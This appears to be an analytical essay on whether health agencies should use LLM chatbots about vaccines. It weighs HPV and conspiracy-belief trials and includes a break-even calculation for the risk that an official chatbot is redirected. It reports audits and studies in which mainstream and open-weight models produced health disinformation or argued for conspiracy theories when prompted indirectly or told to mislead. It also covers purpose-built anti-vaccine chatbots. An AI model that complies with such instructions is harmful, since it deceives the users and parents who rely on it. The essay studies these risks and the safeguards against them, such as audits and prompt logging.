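Gemini would have looked completely safe if the researchers had made only direct requests. Microsoft's Copilot did badly, although it ran on an OpenAI model only slightly older than ChatGPT's. Either OpenAI improved its model a great deal between the two versions, or the controls that each company puts around a model matter a lot. Copilot had also become worse at refusing direct requests since a similar audit in 2023, when it refused them all. ChatGPT and Gemini had improved over the same period.

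The audit covered only English text and myths that scientists refuted long ago. A model may recognize a request for a famous myth more easily than one for a new rumor about a new vaccine.

Claude's perfect score seems to conflict with Study 4, in which it argued for conspiracy theories almost every time, but the two tests differed. Modi and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's own app, with whatever controls the company applies there. Costello and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 through developer access, where they wrote their own system prompt and permitted invented evidence. The topics also differed, and Anthropic told reporters in 2025 that it trains Claude to be cautious about medical claims.

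The difference in versions probably doesn't fully explain the results, because GPT-5.1 shows a similar split. It produced no health disinformation in ChatGPT, yet it usually argued for conspiracy theories when Kowal and colleagues told it to. The type of access probably matters too, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave some false health answers through developer access in 2025. Separating these causes would require testing the same model with the same requests through both a chat app and developer access, which nobody appears to have done. The developer-access results are more relevant for judging a deliberate campaign, because anyone running a misleading chatbot under their own name would need that access or a model of their own.

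Ordinary users who ask about vaccines get much better answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions* reports that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths under default settings, even when the user wrote as a convinced believer. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard in which mainstream chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Neither test included a model that someone had told to mislead.

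No comparable audit of health disinformation seems to exist for models released since mid-2026. These newer models may resist better than earlier ones, but Copilot's decline is a reason not to assume so.

### Chatbots beyond a developer's control

Even a perfect safeguard would work only in the models that have it. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, and train it further on material of their choice. Some of these models promote conspiracy theories without further training. Begmuratov's small student project, *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, found that four open-weight models argued for them in 85 to 100 percent of cases.

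Mike Adams, who founded the website Natural News and the media platform Brighteon, has built chatbots that promote anti-vaccine claims. *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (Respectful Insolence, 2023) quotes his plan to combine open-source systems with millions of documents his team had collected. *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) reports that the first version, Neo, came out in 2024 and that people have used it to draft anti-vaccine petitions. Neo's training material included more than 100,000 Natural News articles. Brighteon advertised a later version, Enoch, as the only AI "trained on reality". *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America’s Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) places Enoch among several chatbots made for right-wing users.

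Natural News uses the safeguards of mainstream models to promote Brighteon's chatbot. Its article *Brighteon AI outperforms Google and X in exposing COVID vaccine risks* (2025) complains that Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 repeat the drug industry's talking points. It praises Brighteon's chatbot for including details such as graphene oxide in the vaccines, although the vaccines contain none. An AI company also could not easily cut Adams off. He writes in Natural News' *There Is No Rogue AI* (2026) that he runs a data center in his own facility.

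Kremidas-Courtney argues that the EU's AI Act leaves a gap because the makers of such a chatbot can call its purpose neutral or educational. He wants regulators to classify chatbots by their function and training data instead. Regulators would then have to decide which bodies of text count as disinformation, which is easier for Natural News than for many other sources.

Nobody appears to have measured whether Neo or Enoch changes what people believe. Tangermann reports in *Conspiracy Theorists Are Creating Special AIs to Agree With Their Bizarre Delusions* that the number of users is unclear, although promotional videos for Neo had tens of thousands of views. Costello and colleagues' results are a poor guide to these chatbots' effects, because their participants had not chosen the chatbot, whereas people who seek out Brighteon's chatbot probably already agree with much of what it tells them.

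Such chatbots may have more influence through what their users share. *Uncensored AI* (Thomas and Schumann, 2026) describes a chatbot of that name that makes false claims about elections and assassinations. Influencers with a combined 3.4 million followers on X posted screenshots of its answers to make conspiracy theories look credible. A screenshot can reach people who would never talk to the chatbot, but it can't respond to their doubts as the chatbot could.

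## Does the dual-use problem count against health agencies using chatbots?

Anti-vaccine chatbots such as Brighteon's exist whether or not health agencies use chatbots, so an agency can't remove the danger by avoiding the technology. It would only avoid the risk that someone might later use its official chatbot to mislead the public. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on what the agency would gain, and for vaccines the gain so far looks small.

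### What an agency would gain

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025), Sehgal, Rai and colleagues compared chatbots with agencies' existing materials. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose child had not had the HPV vaccine, or who were unsure. On average, parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to no message, their own government's written materials, or one of two versions of GPT-4o instructed to encourage vaccination. One version wrote in the model's usual style, and the other wrote at most three sentences at a time. Parents had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting.

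The official materials raised intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), the usual-style chatbot by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the materials still had a detectable effect (0.17). Neither the materials nor the chatbots increased the number of parents who said their child had received the vaccine.

The trial may overstate how well the materials work because, as Sehgal points out in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health’s Existing Tools* (2026), few parents would normally spend three minutes on a government web page. Parents also chose to spend about a minute longer with the usual-style chatbot than with the materials. But more parents dropped out of the two chatbot groups, where 39 and 33 started the main survey without giving a final answer, compared with 9 in the reading group. The trial was also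 smaller than planned, so it could have missed a small lasting effect of the chatbots.

The Chinese trial, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, had a more encouraging result. Among 2,671 parents of middle-school girls, 7.1 percent of those with access to a chatbot had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment within two weeks, compared with 1.8 percent of those who had only the usual local promotion. Most of these parents had only booked. The daughters of 1.3 percent of parents in the chatbot group and 0.1 percent in the other group had received the vaccine.

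The comparison group probably explains part of the difference between the two trials. Usual care is easier to beat than a text that everyone has to read, and good written materials might also have increased bookings in China. Length of use probably explains less of the difference than the two weeks of access suggest, because parents typically logged in once and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, about the minimum in the other trial.

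The two trials also measured different things in different people. About three-quarters of the Chinese parents were already willing to vaccinate, and the chatbot did not detectably increase willingness or confidence in the vaccine. But 49 percent of parents with the chatbot consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18 percent of parents without it. Many asked the chatbot who was eligible, and some asked about prices and appointments. The chatbot seems to have done more to help willing parents act than to persuade unwilling ones. An agency that wants to help willing parents act needs less of the persuasive power that makes chatbots dual-use.

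Longer use doesn't guarantee more persuasion either. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025), Li, Li and colleagues gave 177 vaccine-hesitant adults in Hong Kong either five weeks of online lessons with a built-in chatbot, which may not have been an LLM, or weekly links to government websites. The lessons and chatbot did not clearly reduce hesitancy more than the links did, but they did more to raise readiness for vaccination and trust in the government.

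Chatbots have clearly reduced belief in new conspiracy theories more than written facts have. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. A chatbot lowered belief by 5.6 points more than a list of the known facts in the first case and 6.5 points more in the second. The list lowered belief by only about a point more than a chat about something unrelated. It was a weaker comparison than government HPV materials, because it only stated facts, whereas governments write those materials to encourage vaccination.

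The result may still be relevant to the first days of an outbreak, when an agency has no tested leaflet and rumors are spreading. Evidence that the effect lasts is mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the chatbot were less suspicious about a second attempt two months later. The conversations about Kirk had no clear effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

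### Does abstaining help?

If an agency decides against using a chatbot, people who want to mislead parents can still use one. So harmful uses are not in themselves a reason for an agency to give up a beneficial one.

The further argument for deployment, that false persuasion will go unanswered without an official chatbot, is less convincing. An official chatbot can correct only the people who use it, and those who seek out Brighteon's chatbot are unlikely to. Doctors and leaflets also counter false claims, and mainstream chatbots already reject familiar vaccine myths under their default settings. Other people's ability to misuse the technology gives an agency little reason either to deploy it or to abstain.

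The dual-use argument is stronger when applied to the agency's own chatbot. New leaders, a supplier or an intruder could change the system prompt and redirect every later conversation. Costello and colleagues expect that most models would comply if their operators told them to mislead people, and would probably succeed.

### When official advice changes

New leadership has already changed official vaccine advice in the United States. On 19 November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public-health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. The page, which had said that studies showed no connection, now said that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. The health department told Axios (2025) that the new text reflected "gold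 standard, evidence-based science".

The CDC revised the page again in July 2026 but kept that position, as Funk reported in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement* (2026). In August, the administration was carrying out an order on childhood vaccines from President Trump, who had publicly blamed those vaccines for a rise in autism. Seitz and Armour report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* (2026) that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had still found no evidence of a link between the two.

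The September 2026 version of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* misleads partly through paltering. It notes that autism has become more common as infants have received more vaccines. It quotes official reviews that found too little evidence to accept or reject a link between autism and a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. It acknowledges that reviews found strong evidence against a link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but then dismisses the studies behind those reviews. A chatbot could use much of this material against vaccines without breaking a truth constraint.

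The same leaders who could redirect a chatbot can therefore rewrite a web page, but the page is much easier to monitor because everyone sees the same text. Within a day, journalists had reported the change and Bill Cassidy, a doctor who chairs the Senate's health committee, had objected. A chatbot gives each person a different answer in private, and its system prompt is usually hidden. If new leaders told it to emphasize side effects a little more, outsiders might take months to notice.

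It's less clear that a redirected chatbot would persuade more people than a redirected page. Sehgal and colleagues found that official text encouraged vaccination at least as well as a chatbot, and the same might be true of discouraging it. A chatbot can answer a skeptical reader's objections, but nobody appears to have compared the two as ways of arguing against vaccines. The clearest extra risk of a chatbot is that redirection would be harder to notice.

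When people do notice, they can turn elsewhere. Brown reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (2026) that many pediatricians no longer feel able to refer families to the CDC, and that some are writing their own guidance.

### When a supplier controls the answers

An agency may not control the chatbot it offers. In February 2026, realfood.gov, the US government's website for its new dietary guidelines, invited visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food." Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) reports that the site sent them to the public version of xAI's chatbot. After Nextgov/FCW asked about this, the site replaced "Grok" with "AI", but the link still went to Grok. The White House and the two departments responsible did not answer a question about which safeguards kept the answers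 accurate.

Mullin (2026) reports in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees* that some of Grok's answers contradicted the government's own guidelines. A chatbot that contradicts its operator may make it harder for officials to mislead the public, but it may also undermine officials who are right. The supplier can also change the model or its instructions at any time, so the answers visitors get from a chatbot linked on a government site may change too. In 2025, xAI removed an instruction telling Grok to be "politically incorrect" after Grok had produced antisemitic content.

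Even an honest official chatbot might make people easier to mislead later by raising their trust in AI. The available figures suggest this effect is small. In the first of Costello and colleagues' four bunking studies, debunking raised trust in AI by 0.23 standard deviations. Across all four studies, each extra standard deviation of trust was associated with about 5.4 points more belief change. If trust caused that difference, one honest conversation would make a later deception about 1 point more effective. Repeated use might increase trust further, but frequent AI users were harder to persuade.

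Trust in the agency may matter more. The Hong Kong program raised trust in the government by about half a standard deviation compared with the website links. The added trust is a benefit as long as the advice is good, but it would also help anyone who later used the same channel to mislead people.

### A break-even calculation

An official chatbot could sometimes be redirected to promote falsehoods and still do more good than harm, if this happened rarely enough. Suppose an honest conversation lowers false belief by D points and a redirected one raises it by B points. If p is the chance that a conversation is redirected, the average reduction in false belief is (1 − p)D − pB. The chatbot therefore does net good if p is below D/(D + B).

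The effects from Study 2, in which GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, give a threshold of 12.9/(12.9 + 11.9), or about 52 percent. Those from Study 3, which added a truth constraint, give 10.98/(10.98 + 4.55), or about 71 percent. But the higher figure holds only if whoever redirects the chatbot leaves the constraint in place. If they delete it, B goes back to about 11.9 and the threshold falls to 48 percent, no better than without the constraint.

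These thresholds make deployment look safer than it is. They come from conspiracy beliefs among undecided people, not from decisions about vaccines. They also rest on the assumption that adding a point of false belief does no more harm than removing one does good. For vaccines the harm could be much greater, since a misled parent may leave a child unprotected, while many of the parents a chatbot reassures would have vaccinated anyway. Finally, they compare using the chatbot with doing nothing, although an agency could use a leaflet instead.

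To include the last two considerations, let h be the harm from adding one point of false belief divided by the good from removing one, and let L be how many points an honest leaflet lowers false belief. The chatbot then beats the leaflet only if p is below (D − L)/(D + hB). The values of h and L in the table are only illustrations.

| Assumption | Threshold with Study 2 effects | Threshold with Study 3 effects |
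|---|---|---|
| No leaflet, equal harm | 52% | 71% |
| No leaflet, added false belief three times as harmful | 27% | 45% |
| Leaflet half as effective as the chatbot, equal harm | 26% | 35% |
| Leaflet half as effective, added false belief three times as harmful | 13% | 22% |
| Leaflet as effective as the chatbot | 0% | 0% |

The last row is closest to what Sehgal and colleagues found. If the leaflet works as well as the chatbot, any chance of the chatbot being redirected is too high. But this assumes the leaflet stays accurate, and the CDC's page did not. If the same leaders would corrupt both, the leaflet is no longer a safe alternative, and the choice depends on which would mislead more people before someone corrects it.

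Because p is a share of conversations, it also depends on how long the redirection lasts. If an intruder controlled a steadily used chatbot for one month out of five years, p would be under 2 percent. If new leaders controlled it for two years out of four, p would be 50 percent.

### People who resist

The calculation uses average changes in belief measured right after a conversation. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) argues that researchers rely too heavily on such measures and should also study behavior and longer-term beliefs. This criticism fits the bunking experiments well, but it applies less to the 2024 conspiracy study, which followed people for two months, or to the Chinese trial, which counted vaccinations and bookings.

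Wardle and colleagues also analyzed the transcripts from the 2024 study and found that some participants reacted angrily. One was sick of talking to "a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Others thought the chatbot was gullible, and one did not trust the official government sources it relied on. The researchers suggest that such conversations may have strengthened some people's false beliefs, but they did not measure this.

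The average fall in belief in the 2024 experiment included the people who resisted, so if any of them came to believe more strongly, the effect was too small or too rare to cancel the overall benefit. But an average can hide harm to a minority, and an agency should care about that minority if it includes the parents most opposed to vaccines. An official chatbot might also provoke more resistance than the one in the experiment, because people who distrust the government would know that the government was running it.

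### Conditions for deployment

An agency that still wants a chatbot can take several precautions against different failures. One is a truth constraint, which mainly protects against false claims when the chatbot's operators are honest. Study 3 supports using such a constraint, but only for one model and only for conspiracy theories.

Choosing the right model could give more protection against a hostile operator. If a redirected chatbot resisted promoting vaccine myths as GPT-5.2 resisted promoting conspiracy theories, redirection would do little harm even if it were likely. But the model might misjudge claims about a new vaccine because its information is out of date, and the supplier's next version might follow harmful instructions more readily.

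Publishing the system prompt would make it harder for new leaders to redirect the chatbot unnoticed. Wardle and colleagues want researchers to disclose their prompts, system instructions and model versions, mainly so that others can tell what produced a result. An agency would have to publish the prompt it actually uses, and even that wouldn't reveal changes the supplier made to the model. A dated log of every change to the prompt, the model and the chatbot's reference documents would help, especially if an outside body kept it. When realfood.gov stopped naming Grok, the public could see the earlier wording because Nextgov/FCW had taken a screenshot. These are reasons to expect publication and logging to help, but the truth constraint has stronger support.

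Outside audits can catch false answers whatever their cause, including an unannounced change by the supplier. The audit of consumer chatbots in late 2025, for example, exposed Gemini's weakness to indirect requests. Auditors would need to test both direct and indirect requests and repeat the tests after every update. They would learn more from real conversations, but these contain personal details about health and beliefs. Wardle and colleagues warn that these details can identify people even after researchers remove their names.

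Telling users that they are talking to an AI, and who runs it, prevents covert persuasion but does little to stop the chatbot from misleading them. The bunking chatbots increased false beliefs even though participants knew they were talking to an AI.

None of these precautions would stop leaders who openly want an agency's chatbot to cast doubt on vaccines. The CDC changed its page publicly and had not restored the old text after ten months of criticism. An agency worried about this could use a scripted chatbot, whose answers staff write in advance. Sehgal and colleagues cite two trials in China in which scripted or partly scripted chatbots, working within wider health services, increased pneumococcal vaccination and HIV self-testing. New leaders could rewrite the script, but if the agency published it, anyone could check every answer, as they can with a web page. Like a leaflet, a scripted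 chatbot can't respond to each parent's reasons as freely as an LLM can. But in the one trial that directly compared an LLM chatbot with official materials over several weeks, the materials did at least as well.
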